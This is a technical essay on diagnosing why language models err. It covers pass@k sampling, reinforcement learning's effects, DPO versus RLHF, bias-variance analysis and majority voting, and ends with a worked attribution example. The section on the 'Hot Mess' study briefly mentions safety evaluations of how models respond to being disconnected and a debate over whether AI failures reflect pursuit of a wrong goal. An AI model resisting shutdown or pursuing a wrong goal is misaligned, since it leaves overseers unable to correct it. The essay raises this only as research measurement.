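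Kalai and colleagues' example is the trigram model, a common design in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and the same sentence starting with "He" should continue with "his mind". Both end in "out of", so a trigram model gives "her mind" the same probability after each. Any threshold therefore accepts it in both cases or rejects it in both, and is wrong once. The same is true of "his mind", so opt(G) is 1/2 and the bound is:

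error ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/2) × 1/2 = 1/2

A direct calculation gives the same figure. If the model outputs "her mind" 70% of the time, it is wrong 30% of the time after "She" and 70% of the time after "He", an average of 50%.

A model that used the previous eight words would have the pronoun in its context. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 2.5 billion possible two-word contexts and about 4 × 10³⁷ eight-word ones, so it would need vastly more text to learn from. Lengthening the context would largely replace a limit on what the model can represent with a shortage of training data.

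Nobody can calculate opt(G) for a modern language model, because that would mean searching every setting of its weights. Any trained model gives an upper limit on opt(G), but a lower limit requires an argument like the one about "out of", in which the model can't distinguish two prompts that need different answers. That argument works when a program cuts off a long document before the relevant passage, but not for letter counting, because a word's tokens determine its letters.

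### Four tests, from cheapest to most expensive

Since developers can rarely prove that a behaviour is impossible, they usually look for evidence that it is possible.

| Test | What success shows | Why failure shows less |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the prompt and allow more reasoning | The existing weights can produce the behaviour | Another wording might have worked |
| Draw many answers and select with the reference judgement | The policy gives some probability to a right answer | Right answers may be too rare to appear |
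| Fine-tune on outputs that the reference judgement approves | Some setting of the weights works, and training can find it | Another training method might have found it |
| Train the same design at several sizes | A model of some size can learn the behaviour from the available data | All the sizes may share a shortage of data or a flaw in the design |

### Rewording the prompt and allowing more reasoning

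DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but DeepSeek-R1, which is built on the same base model, counted them correctly. This shows that some setting of the weights in this architecture can count those letters. R1 had extra training, so its success doesn't show that V3 needed only a better prompt.

However, the result depends on whether the model can reason in writing before it answers. Each token it writes gives it another round of computation and something to refer back to, so a model may be able to count letter by letter but unable to give the total immediately. The developer has to state whether such reasoning is allowed, because the best achievable error rate may differ with and without it.

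In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) applied the rewording test to factual questions. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B each question in many equivalent wordings, with several instructions and levels of randomness. They counted a wrong answer as recoverable if any of these variations produced the right one.

| Instructions | Recoverable | Never right, always confident | Never right, unsure at least once |
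|---|---|---|---|
| Give only the answer | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| "I don't know" also allowed | 64% | 4% | 32% |

About ten rewordings were enough for fairly stable labels. More rewordings can only move errors into the recoverable group, so the 36% is an upper limit on the share of errors that came from knowledge the model couldn't reach. When the instructions allowed "I don't know", the models expressed uncertainty at least once on most of these questions.

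The 62% is harder to interpret, because a model can also get the right answer by luck. If a question has ten plausible answers, a model that picks one at random will be right at least once in ten tries 65% of the time. On recoverable questions, the models answered a median of only 13–17% of the 30 rewordings correctly, which could reflect informed guessing. A stricter test would require the right answer to be the most common one across all the rewordings.

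Kim and colleagues have some evidence that the distinction is useful anyway. Seven methods for correcting hallucinations, given only the original question, fixed about 30% of the recoverable errors they flagged but only 4% of the confident, unrecoverable ones. They also audited 91 papers on hallucination and found that most of those that concluded a model needed outside knowledge had never tested another wording.

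An answer can also improve after a change to its text even if the model never knew the correct fact. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, took 111 wrong answers from three models, replaced the first wrong fact in each and let the model continue. Inserting the correct fact cut the share of answers with a later error from 92.5% to 48.1%. Inserting a different wrong fact worked about as well, so the improvement doesn't show that the models knew the correct fact and were misled by an early slip. When Sadi and colleagues asked for each fact on its own, the models got only 2 of the 111 right. Each question was asked only once, and rewording it might have recovered a few more, but missing knowledge is the better explanation for most of these errors.

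### Sampling many answers and training on the right ones

If no wording works, the developer can draw many answers to the original prompt and look for a right one. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If each answer is right with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent sample has a 1% chance of being correct, pass@1 is 1% and pass@256 is 92%. A correct answer among the 256 samples shows that the policy can produce it, but a user who gets one sample still sees a wrong answer 99% of the time.

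Fine-tuning the model on the approved answers tests whether training can make it give them often. The developer should measure accuracy on both the training examples and examples held out of training.

| Training examples | Held-out examples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | Mostly right | The model can represent and learn the behaviour |
| Mostly right | Mostly wrong | The model has memorised the examples but needs more data, or can't represent the general rule |
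| Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong | The training method failed, or the model can't represent the behaviour |

Performance on training problems and on held-out problems can diverge gradually. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model for 20 passes through the same problems. After the fifth pass, its success rate on those problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while its accuracy on held-out problems stayed at around 72%. The model could still fit the training problems better, so the plateau on held-out problems did not mean it had run out of capacity.

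Poor results from one fine-tuning method are weak evidence that a model can't learn the right behaviour. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own correct solutions, which raised its accuracy on a maths benchmark from 29.8% to 39.8%. When training also discouraged choices that led to wrong solutions, accuracy reached 50.2%, about the same as with reinforcement learning (49.6%). At least some of the errors left by the first method were therefore not due to the model's small size.

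### Comparing sizes and designs

Suppose the developer trains three versions of the assistant with the reference judgement. The original gets 14% of prompts wrong, one four times as large gets 10.5% wrong, and one 16 times as large gets 8.75% wrong. The first increase in size lowers the error rate by 3.5 percentage points and the second lowers it by 1.75. If each further fourfold increase lowers it by half as much as the one before, the error rate will approach 7%.

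This estimate is sensitive to small changes in the largest model's rate. If that rate were 8.25%, the same method would give a limit of 4.2%, and if it were 9.25%, the limit would be 8.6%. Even with 10,000 test prompts, the 95% interval around 8.75% is about ±0.55 points, so sampling error alone could produce either rate. Including more model sizes makes the fit more stable, but it can't show that the trend will continue.

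The 7-point difference between the original model's error rate and the limit also combines the representation gap with the training shortfall, because larger models are often easier to train. To separate them, the developer can fine-tune the original model on approved answers from the largest one. If this lowers its error rate from 14% to 11%, at least 3 of the 7 points were training shortfall and at most 4 are representation gap, assuming the 7% limit is right.

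In practice, results can vary unevenly with model size. Sadi and colleagues asked two families of models, Pythia and Mamba, for 111 facts, such as capitals and who wrote well-known books. Pythia models use attention, which lets them look back at every earlier token, while Mamba models carry forward a running summary of the text. Both families learned from the same text with the same tokens.

| Size (parameters) | Facts right, Pythia | Facts right, Mamba |
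|---|---|---|
| 130–160 million | 5 | 15 |
| 370–410 million | 41 | 54 |
| 790 million–1 billion | 27 | 97 |
| 1.4 billion | 83 | 105 |
| 2.8 billion | 95 | 103 |

A developer who stopped testing at the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model might have concluded that increasing model size no longer helped. The 790-million-parameter Mamba model, trained on the same text, got 97 facts right, so that text must have contained enough information to learn at least 70 of the facts that the slightly larger Pythia model missed. Sadi and colleagues asked for each fact in only one way, so Pythia may have learned some of the facts it got wrong.

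On 200 much harder questions, each of the 2.8-billion-parameter models got only three right. Changing the design didn't change the score, but with scores this low, the test could hardly have detected an effect.

Architecture mattered more when Sadi and colleagues planted a false statement in a text and then asked about it. The largest Pythia model repeated the falsehood in 650 of 666 cases, and the largest Mamba model in 566. The difference also appeared on facts that both models had got right without the text. But the prompt included worked examples with instructions to answer only from the text, so repeating the planted statement was arguably correct. Attention caused more errors here only if the target classifier counts that repetition as an error.

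### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or selects among them

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing right answers more common. If so, more of this training won't help with a problem that the model never gets right across many samples. The debate is mostly about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a checker or a set of tests grades the answers.

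Much of the case for selection comes from pass@k. According to Chen and colleagues, Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that RLVR raises pass@1 but that the base model often solves more problems when both models get many attempts. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k. Training can even remove abilities, and *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces these losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. Most groups of sampled answers to such a problem contain no correct answer, so training may settle on a wrong approach before it samples a correct answer.

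Comparisons of individual tokens also suggest selection. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after RLVR. The next-token probabilities barely changed at more than 83% of positions with one training method and more than 98% with another. Supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions. When the team inserted a small share of the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers, the base model gradually recovered the gain in accuracy. Inserting a similarly small share of the base model's tokens into the trained model's answers removed the gain.

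Akgül and colleagues report that changing 1.0–4.1% of tokens recovers the entire gain from reinforcement learning, but their experiment guaranteed full recovery. They had both models always choose their most likely token and used the trained model's token wherever the two disagreed, which reproduces the trained model's answer.

Their cheaper training method is better evidence. It used the base model's own answers to 50 problems and changed the model mainly at points where the next token was uncertain. For about $5, it raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on six maths benchmarks from 35.1% to 47.2%. Two versions trained with reinforcement learning averaged 41.0% and 48.5%, at estimated costs of $600 and $6,300. The base model's own answers therefore contained most of what was needed to improve it on these benchmarks.

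Chen and colleagues argue that a fall in pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 sampled answers is right, doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. If one of eight sampled answers to a problem is right, the chance of a right answer on each try is probably around 1/8, which makes pass@256 almost 100%. Further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so reduce its chances on other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth training passes, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

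After training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before. The newly solved problems suggest but don't prove that training added an ability, because the base model might already have solved them occasionally. A model that solves a problem once in 500 tries will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues also trained only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks, even though training could only discourage wrong answers.

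Models can also learn to combine skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model got 69.4% of the chains right, compared with 40.3% after training on single problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving simple skills until the model can use them together.

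Both sides can be right. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each step right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem about six times in a million tries, so 256 samples will almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 35% of the time. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but for practical purposes it has gained an ability. Training that changes only a few decisive tokens could have the same effect.

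The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that the results also depend on the starting model and the length of training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned sequence of problems can teach a model to solve problems its base model could not. A developer whose assistant fails the sampling test should therefore try training it on easier, related problems before concluding that the model is too small.

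### Why recognising a good answer can be easier than producing one

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. Many tasks are similarly easier to check than to solve, so a reward model may be easier to learn than a policy that gets the highest scores from it.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* uses this idea to explain why training with a reward model often works better than training directly on the same human comparisons, even though a reward model can't add information to the comparisons and may lose some. In the experiment, a language model learned to summarise posts, and GPT-4o judged its summaries against human-written ones. With direct training, a 1.4-billion-parameter model won 49.7% of the time. In another run, a reward model of the same size, trained on the same human comparisons, ranked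 new summaries from the language model, which then trained on the best and worst of them and won 56.1% of the time. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rates were 54.9% with direct training and 60.8% with a reward model.

The proposed explanation is that the comparisons are enough to learn a simple rule for recognising good summaries, so reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that do well by that rule. The experiments are evidence against several other explanations, such as extra training steps, but don't conclusively rule them all out.

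A grader that reliably recognises right answers is no evidence that a policy of the same size can write them. Recognising right answers can also be hard, as Zhou and colleagues found when they tested graders without an answer key.

### RLHF and DPO when a model class is too small

The direct method in that experiment was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which treats the policy as its own reward model. It gives each answer an implied reward:

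implied reward = β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

β is the strength of the KL penalty. DPO looks for the policy whose implied rewards best predict the annotators' choices. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare it with RLHF, which trains a separate reward model first. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and they score each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

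| Policy class contains the best policy | Reward class contains the true reward | Which does better |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Neither, since both find the best policy |
| No | Yes | RLHF finds the best policy in the class, and DPO may do worse |
| Yes | No | DPO finds the best policy, and RLHF may do worse |
| No | No | Neither if the two classes match, otherwise it depends on the task |

When only the policy class is too small, collecting new comparisons of the policy's own outputs doesn't always close the gap between DPO and RLHF. When the policy and reward-model classes are both too small but match, collecting these comparisons can make DPO better than RLHF. Shi and colleagues' experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model agree with the theory when only one class is too small.

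*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) explains what goes wrong with a small policy class. In statistics, a method is misspecified when none of its candidate models can match the process that generated the data. If no policy in the class implies the true rewards, DPO selects the policy whose implied rewards match them most closely, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data.

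Their example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy starts by giving each the same probability and has one adjustable number, θ. It gives the answers probabilities in proportion to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can't make A more likely without making B less likely. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, with just enough of the others for a separate reward model to learn all three rewards. With β = 1, the results are roughly:

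| | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| RLHF | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

DPO raises θ to match the many comparisons in which A beats C. This increase makes the best answer rare and leaves the policy worse than before training. If the data had contained equal numbers of all three comparisons, DPO would have raised the average reward to about 2.17.

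The labels in the example follow the true rewards exactly, but this failure is easy to mistake for bad preference data because the policy prefers A to B when the annotators prefer B. Training a separate reward model on the same comparisons and using it for reinforcement learning would show whether the data or the policy class is at fault. Gopalan and colleagues also propose AuxDPO, which adds adjustable numbers to the implied rewards during training so that the policy class limits them less. In their tests on language models, AuxDPO matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

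RLHF can also have an advantage when the reward-model and policy classes are both large enough but data is scarce. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which only k of d features affect one part of the reward. A reward model can use this sparsity to learn from roughly k × log d comparisons, whereas DPO needs roughly d. With 10 relevant features out of 4,096, that is about 83 comparisons against 4,096, ignoring constant factors. A DPO policy may therefore do poorly on a small dataset even though the policy class contains the right behaviour, and training a separate reward model could reduce the shortfall.

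## What repeated sampling of the same model can and cannot show

Asking a finished model the same question 30 times shows whether it repeats one mistake or makes different ones. This takes much less compute than replacing a grader or fine-tuning a policy, each of which requires at least one training run. But the pattern alone doesn't identify the source of the mistakes, because reward-model error, policy limits and irreducible noise can each produce both repeated and scattered mistakes.

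### Bias and variance, with and without retraining

Statisticians split a predictor's average squared error into three terms:

error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise

Bias is the distance between the average prediction and the truth. Variance is how much predictions scatter around their average, and irreducible noise is the scatter in the truth. The classical decomposition averages predictions over many models of the same design, each trained with different data or a different random seed.

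In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) averaged over repeated runs of one trained model, which changes what bias and variance mean. Suppose a developer trains ten copies of a model. Nine always correctly answer that 391 is not prime (it is 17 × 23), and the tenth always answers that it is. Across the ten copies, 90% of the error is variance. If the developer has only the tenth copy and samples it repeatedly, the same mistake is pure bias. Repeated sampling therefore can't show whether a consistent mistake comes from bad luck in one training run.

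How much of a model's error counts as bias also depends on the sampling settings. A model that always picks its most likely next token gives the same answer every time, so all of its errors count as bias.

Hägele and colleagues also set the irreducible noise to zero, which assumes that every question has one definite answer and that every answer key is right. This leaves two terms, and their main measure is the share of the error that comes from variance:

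error = bias² + variance

variance share = total variance / total error, summed over all questions

For multiple-choice questions, they used a version based on probabilities:

average of −log(probability of the right answer) = KL(y ‖ f̄) + average of KL(f̄ ‖ f)

Here y puts all the probability on the right answer, f is the model's probabilities in one run, and f̄ is their geometric mean over the runs, rescaled to add up to 1. The first term on the right is the bias and the second is the variance. Suppose a question has two options and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.9 in one run and 0.1 in another. Then f̄ gives each option 0.5, the bias is 0.69, the variance is 0.51 and the variance share is 42%.

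The calculation is simpler for code, where each test passes or fails. If a test passes in a fraction p of the runs, the bias term is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). They add up to 1 − p, the failure rate, so the variance share for a single test is p. Two sets of results can have the same average accuracy but different variance shares. For example, if one test always passes and another always fails, the average accuracy is 50% and the variance share is zero. If both pass half the time, the average accuracy is still 50%, but the variance share is also 50%.

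### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. They ran each question from MMLU and from GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, three times with each of ten sets of worked examples. They also ran SWE-bench Verified 30 times and asked safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. Safety questions without fixed options gave no target for measuring bias, so the researchers measured only how much the answers varied.

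The variance share rose with reasoning length or, in coding tasks, with the number of actions. Because models reason longer on harder questions, Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had a much higher variance share, although accuracy was similar.

The results for model size were mixed. On easy MMLU questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose as models grew, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small models learned to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a curve. Increasing their size reduced bias faster than variance.

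Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts, and the bias stayed the same.

### Objections to the study

Hägele and colleagues called the share of error due to variance "incoherence" and suggested that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that a ratio can't support this. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost completely "incoherent" despite making hardly any errors, and a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would be perfectly coherent.

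He also argued that the paper's abstract emphasised the settings in which larger models had a higher variance share, even though most of the experiments showed no change or a decrease. He added that the small models' bias in the imitation experiment came from a lack of ability, so it is weak evidence about whether a capable model would pursue the wrong goal.

The researchers partly agreed, replying that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name and that some of their writing had overstated the implications. The revised blog post says the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence is inconsistent. It defends the ratio as a measure of the kind of errors a model makes rather than how many, and calls the result on longer tasks the most robust finding.

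Comparing attempts at the same question removes differences in difficulty, but a long argument may make more of the options look plausible than a short one. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the question, whichever model was answering. The correlation between length and variation would be real, but making a model reason for less time wouldn't necessarily make it more consistent. In fact, when Hägele and colleagues raised the models' reasoning budgets, the variance share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

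For error attribution, the most important limitation is that the bias term, as Hägele and colleagues note, combines the model's departure from its training objective with the objective's departure from what the designers intended. A faulty grader causes something close to the second. The researchers believe the second departure was negligible in their tasks, so the study offers little evidence about how errors from a bad reward model behave.

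The bias term also includes mistakes in the benchmark. If the answer key for an MMLU question is wrong, a model that answers correctly in all 30 runs will appear to have a large bias.

### Three questions put to a vote

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, returns the most common answer from several runs. It can help diagnose errors if the developer has the correct answers to compare with the majority answers.

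| Question | Right in a single run | Bias² | Variance | Right by a majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is 391 a prime number? | 60% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 85% |
| Does the cheapest of these phones support 5G? | 10% | 0.81 | 0.09 | Almost never |
| Will my next coin toss land heads or tails? | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |

On the question about 391, a single sample is wrong 40% of the time, but a majority vote over 101 samples is right 98% of the time. So 40% is not the lowest error rate the model can reach with the same information. Voting reduces the error more than averaging here because it turns a 60–40 split into a definite answer, while averaging would leave the bias term of 0.16 in place.

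On the phone question, voting makes the model less accurate because it discards the one run in ten that was right. The model's consistency could come from a grader that rewarded a false "yes", but it would look the same if the model had learned a wrong rule.

The model's calls of the coin toss vary about as much as its answers about 391, yet no number of votes helps, because nothing available to the model predicts the toss. What matters for the floor is the variance of the target. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives the standard identity for a fixed prediction:

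average squared error = variance of the target + (average of the target − prediction)²

If a fair coin flip is recorded as 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the variance of the outcome is 0.25. A model that always predicts heads adds a squared bias of 0.25, so its expected squared error is 0.5. Its answers don't vary between runs, yet it is wrong half the time. A developer who assumes that there is no irreducible noise will count the whole 0.5 as bias, including the 0.25 that no model could avoid.

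*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) asked several language models for a coin flip in 50 different wordings, and all of them favoured heads. If a model calls heads 70% of the time, a majority vote over 25 samples will call heads about 98% of the time. Voting makes the model's answers more consistent but no more accurate, because either call is right half the time for a fair coin.

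### How wrong answers cluster

When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, express the condition as a "truth margin":

margin = p − κ(1 − p)

Let p be the share of runs that are right, and κ the share of the wrong runs that give the most common wrong answer. The margin is then p − κ(1 − p), the share of all runs that are right minus the share that give the most common wrong answer. Suppose the model is right 30% of the time. If its wrong answers are spread evenly over seven alternatives, the margin is 0.3 − 0.7/7 = 0.2 and more votes help. If half of the wrong runs give the same answer, the margin is 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05 and more votes eventually make that wrong answer win. Drawing more samples from the same model doesn't change p or κ, so it can't change the sign of the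 margin.

Negative margins are common on hard questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers to each of 198 GPQA questions from two small models. Compared with a single answer, voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because accuracy rose a great deal on a few questions. The averages alone therefore don't show most of the losses. For the same reason, *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), which studies methods for replacing the majority's answer, separately counts wrong answers that become correct and correct answers that become wrong.

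A mixture of easy and hard questions can also make accuracy rise and then fall as votes are added, a pattern that *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites from earlier research. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 40% of the time on the other half. Its overall accuracy is 65.0% with one vote, 66.2% with three and 65.4% with five, and it approaches 50% as more votes are added. The best number of votes therefore depends on the mix of questions, and the gain from voting doesn't measure how much of the error is avoidable.

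Reasoning seems to make a model's wrong answers match each other more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing their weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on a maths benchmark, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average.

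This result need not contradict Hägele and colleagues' apparently opposite finding, because the two studies measure different things. Althoubi compares wrong answers only with one another. If a model gives the right answer in half of its runs and the same wrong answer in the other half, its errors match perfectly, yet half of its error is variance by the pass-or-fail calculation. Althoubi also compares reasoning with no reasoning, whereas Hägele and colleagues compare longer reasoning with shorter.

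Larger models don't necessarily make fewer consistent errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's default answer. On science and trivia questions, errors that varied across samples fell sharply as Qwen and Llama models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Tan and colleagues suspect that self-consistent errors come from misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training, but they did not test either cause.

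### Choosing the next test

Each source can produce either pattern, so the developer needs a further test to tell the sources apart.

| Source | How it can produce consistent errors | How it can produce scattered errors | Test that decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | It rewarded a false "yes" about 5G | It rewarded guessing, so the model gives a new birthday each time | Train again with the reference judgement as grader |
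| Training shortfall | The model learned a wrong rule from too few examples | The model can use the right method but often slips | Fine-tune on approved outputs and test on new questions |
| Representation gap | The model can't distinguish two prompts and gives both the same answer | It can't distinguish them and alternates between two answers | Train larger models and other designs |
| Missing information | The model always calls heads | The model calls heads and tails about equally often | Supply the information, if it exists, and ask again |
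| Ambiguous judgement | The model always recommends a job that half the experts would decline | Its recommendation changes from run to run | Collect repeat labels from the experts |
| Faulty answer key or test | The key rejects a right answer every time | An unreliable test passes and fails the same code | Have experts check the question and rerun the test |

Before choosing a test, the developer should try rewording the question, as described earlier. Even if the right answer never appears in 30 runs, the model could still give it almost 10% of the time.

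Repeated grading, like repeated answering, can miss errors that are consistent. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), AI judges made 2,014 errors in 23,170 judgements. Of those errors, 60% were on items where the judges' verdicts were highly consistent, so checking whether a judge agrees with itself would miss most of them.

A different model can sometimes reveal errors that repeated sampling of the first model misses. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. If a second model trained on similar text gets the answer right, missing information is less likely to explain the first model's mistake. Agreement between models is harder to interpret. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* found that different AI judges shared many of their consistent errors, so combining them did not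 expose those errors. When several models give the same supposedly wrong answer, it makes sense to check the answer key first, since that takes much less work than retraining any of them.

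## A complete attribution worked through with numbers

The assistant and all the figures in this example are invented. It answers factual and advice questions without a search engine, and a reward model graded it during training. The scoring rule requires a definite answer, so "I don't know" counts as an error. The developer can afford either a better reward model or a larger policy and wants to know which would remove more errors.

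### From raw counts to four error rates

The developer first runs 20 answers, ten known to be right and ten known to be wrong, through the software that collects and scores answers. It scores all 20 correctly. This check takes an afternoon and rules out the most basic faults.

The developer then draws 1,000 prompts at random from recent use, all written after the model's training data ends, and excludes them from all later training. Experts mark 212 of the deployed policy's answers as wrong. A second group rechecks all 1,000 verdicts and finds that 16 of those 212 answers were right and 4 of the other 788 were wrong. The corrected number of wrong answers is 212 − 16 + 4 = 200, or 20% of the sample.

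Two groups of prompts determine the floor. Forty are about facts that appear nowhere in the training data, so a guess will almost certainly be wrong. Another 100 are requests for advice on which informed experts still disagree after repeat labelling. For these, the reference judgement is the verdict of one expert chosen at random, and the most popular recommendation is judged wrong 30% of the time. That makes 40 + 30 = 70 expected errors, or 7% of the 1,000 prompts. The developer assumes that the other 860 can be answered correctly from the available information.

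An audit shows that the reward model accepts 80 of the deployed policy's 200 wrong answers. Some of those answers may have been wrong before reinforcement learning began, so the audit can't show how many errors the reward model caused. The developer therefore trains the same starting model again, with the same 3,000 training prompts and the same KL penalty. Experts can't mark every output of a training run, so they write a detailed answer sheet for each training prompt, and a strong judging model uses it to mark the outputs. Experts then mark the new policy's answers to the 1,000 test prompts and find 140 errors, or 14%.

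Finally, the developer looks for the best policy of the same size. They try longer training, more answer sheets and fine-tuning on a larger model's approved answers, then choose the most accurate policy using 500 separate prompts. That policy makes 110 errors (11%) on the 1,000 test prompts.

| Step | Data | Result | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the pipeline | 20 answers of known quality | All scores correct | A right answer fails, so repair the pipeline first |
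| Measure the total error | 1,000 new prompts, two rounds of expert verdicts | 20% | Faulty verdicts explain most of the errors |
| Estimate the floor | Repeat expert labels and a search of the training data | 7% | The floor is close to the total |
| Replace the grader | 3,000 answer sheets and at least one new training run | 14% | Little error remains above the floor |
| Search for a better policy of the same size | Approved answers and several training methods | 11% | Further methods bring no improvement |

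The developer can stop when no plausible result of the next step would change the decision. If the new grader had lowered the error rate to 9%, only 2 points would have remained above the floor, and a larger policy could hardly have reduced errors as much as the grader did. At the actual rate of 14%, 7 points remain, more than the 6-point grader gap, so the last step is worth the expense.

### Uncertainty from the choice of prompts

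A different 1,000 prompts would have given slightly different figures. For the total error rate, the 95% interval extends on either side by:

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 1,000) = 2.5 points

If the developer had tested the two graders' policies on separate sets of 1,000 prompts, both samples would add uncertainty to the grader gap:

1.96 × √((0.20 × 0.80 + 0.14 × 0.86) / 1,000) = 3.3 points

Testing both policies on the same prompts gives a narrower interval. Here, 9% of prompts go from wrong to right with the new grader and 3% go from right to wrong. The policies are both right or both wrong on the other 88%, so chance differences in the difficulty of those prompts cancel out. The interval is now:

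1.96 × √((0.09 + 0.03 − 0.06²) / 1,000) = 2.1 points

Matching this with separate samples would take about 2,400 prompts for each policy.

Drawing several answers to each prompt can narrow the interval further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise in a model's answers, and finds that the answers usually contribute more when two models face the same questions. If answer noise accounts for three-quarters of the variance here, five answers per prompt would reduce the 2.1 points to about 1.3, but would require 10,000 expert verdicts.

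Even a sensible paired test can leave a small difference unresolved. *CoTrace* (2026), a study of agents that carry out tasks in a computer terminal, compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on 300 coding tasks. The trained model solved 33 tasks that the original failed, and the original solved 27 that the trained model failed. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 52% of the time.

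These formulas assume that the prompts are independent. If the 1,000 prompts were 250 questions in four wordings each, the 2.5 points could grow to 5. *evalci* (2026), which describes a program for comparing evaluations, cites research in which accounting for repeated questions more than tripled the standard error. The usual remedy is to resample whole questions with all their wordings, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does.

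### Uncertainty from training

Testing more prompts doesn't show whether another run of the same training would produce an equally good policy. Published estimates of this variation differ widely. *MLToolBench* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning three times from one starting model and found standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 points. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents tried to improve a small Qwen model, most standard deviations were between 1 and 3 points, but one reached 6.9. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a 7.7-point range across three fine-tuning runs that differed only in their random seed. This range was larger than the effect of any data or method change the paper tested.

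If s is the standard deviation between runs and r is the number of runs with each grader, the interval for the grader gap is roughly:

1.96 × √(1.08² + 2s²/r)

The 1.08 is the standard error from the paired test.

| Standard deviation between runs | One run with each grader | Four runs with each grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | ±3.5 | ±2.5 |
| 2 points | ±5.9 | ±3.5 |
| 5 points | ±14.0 | ±7.2 |

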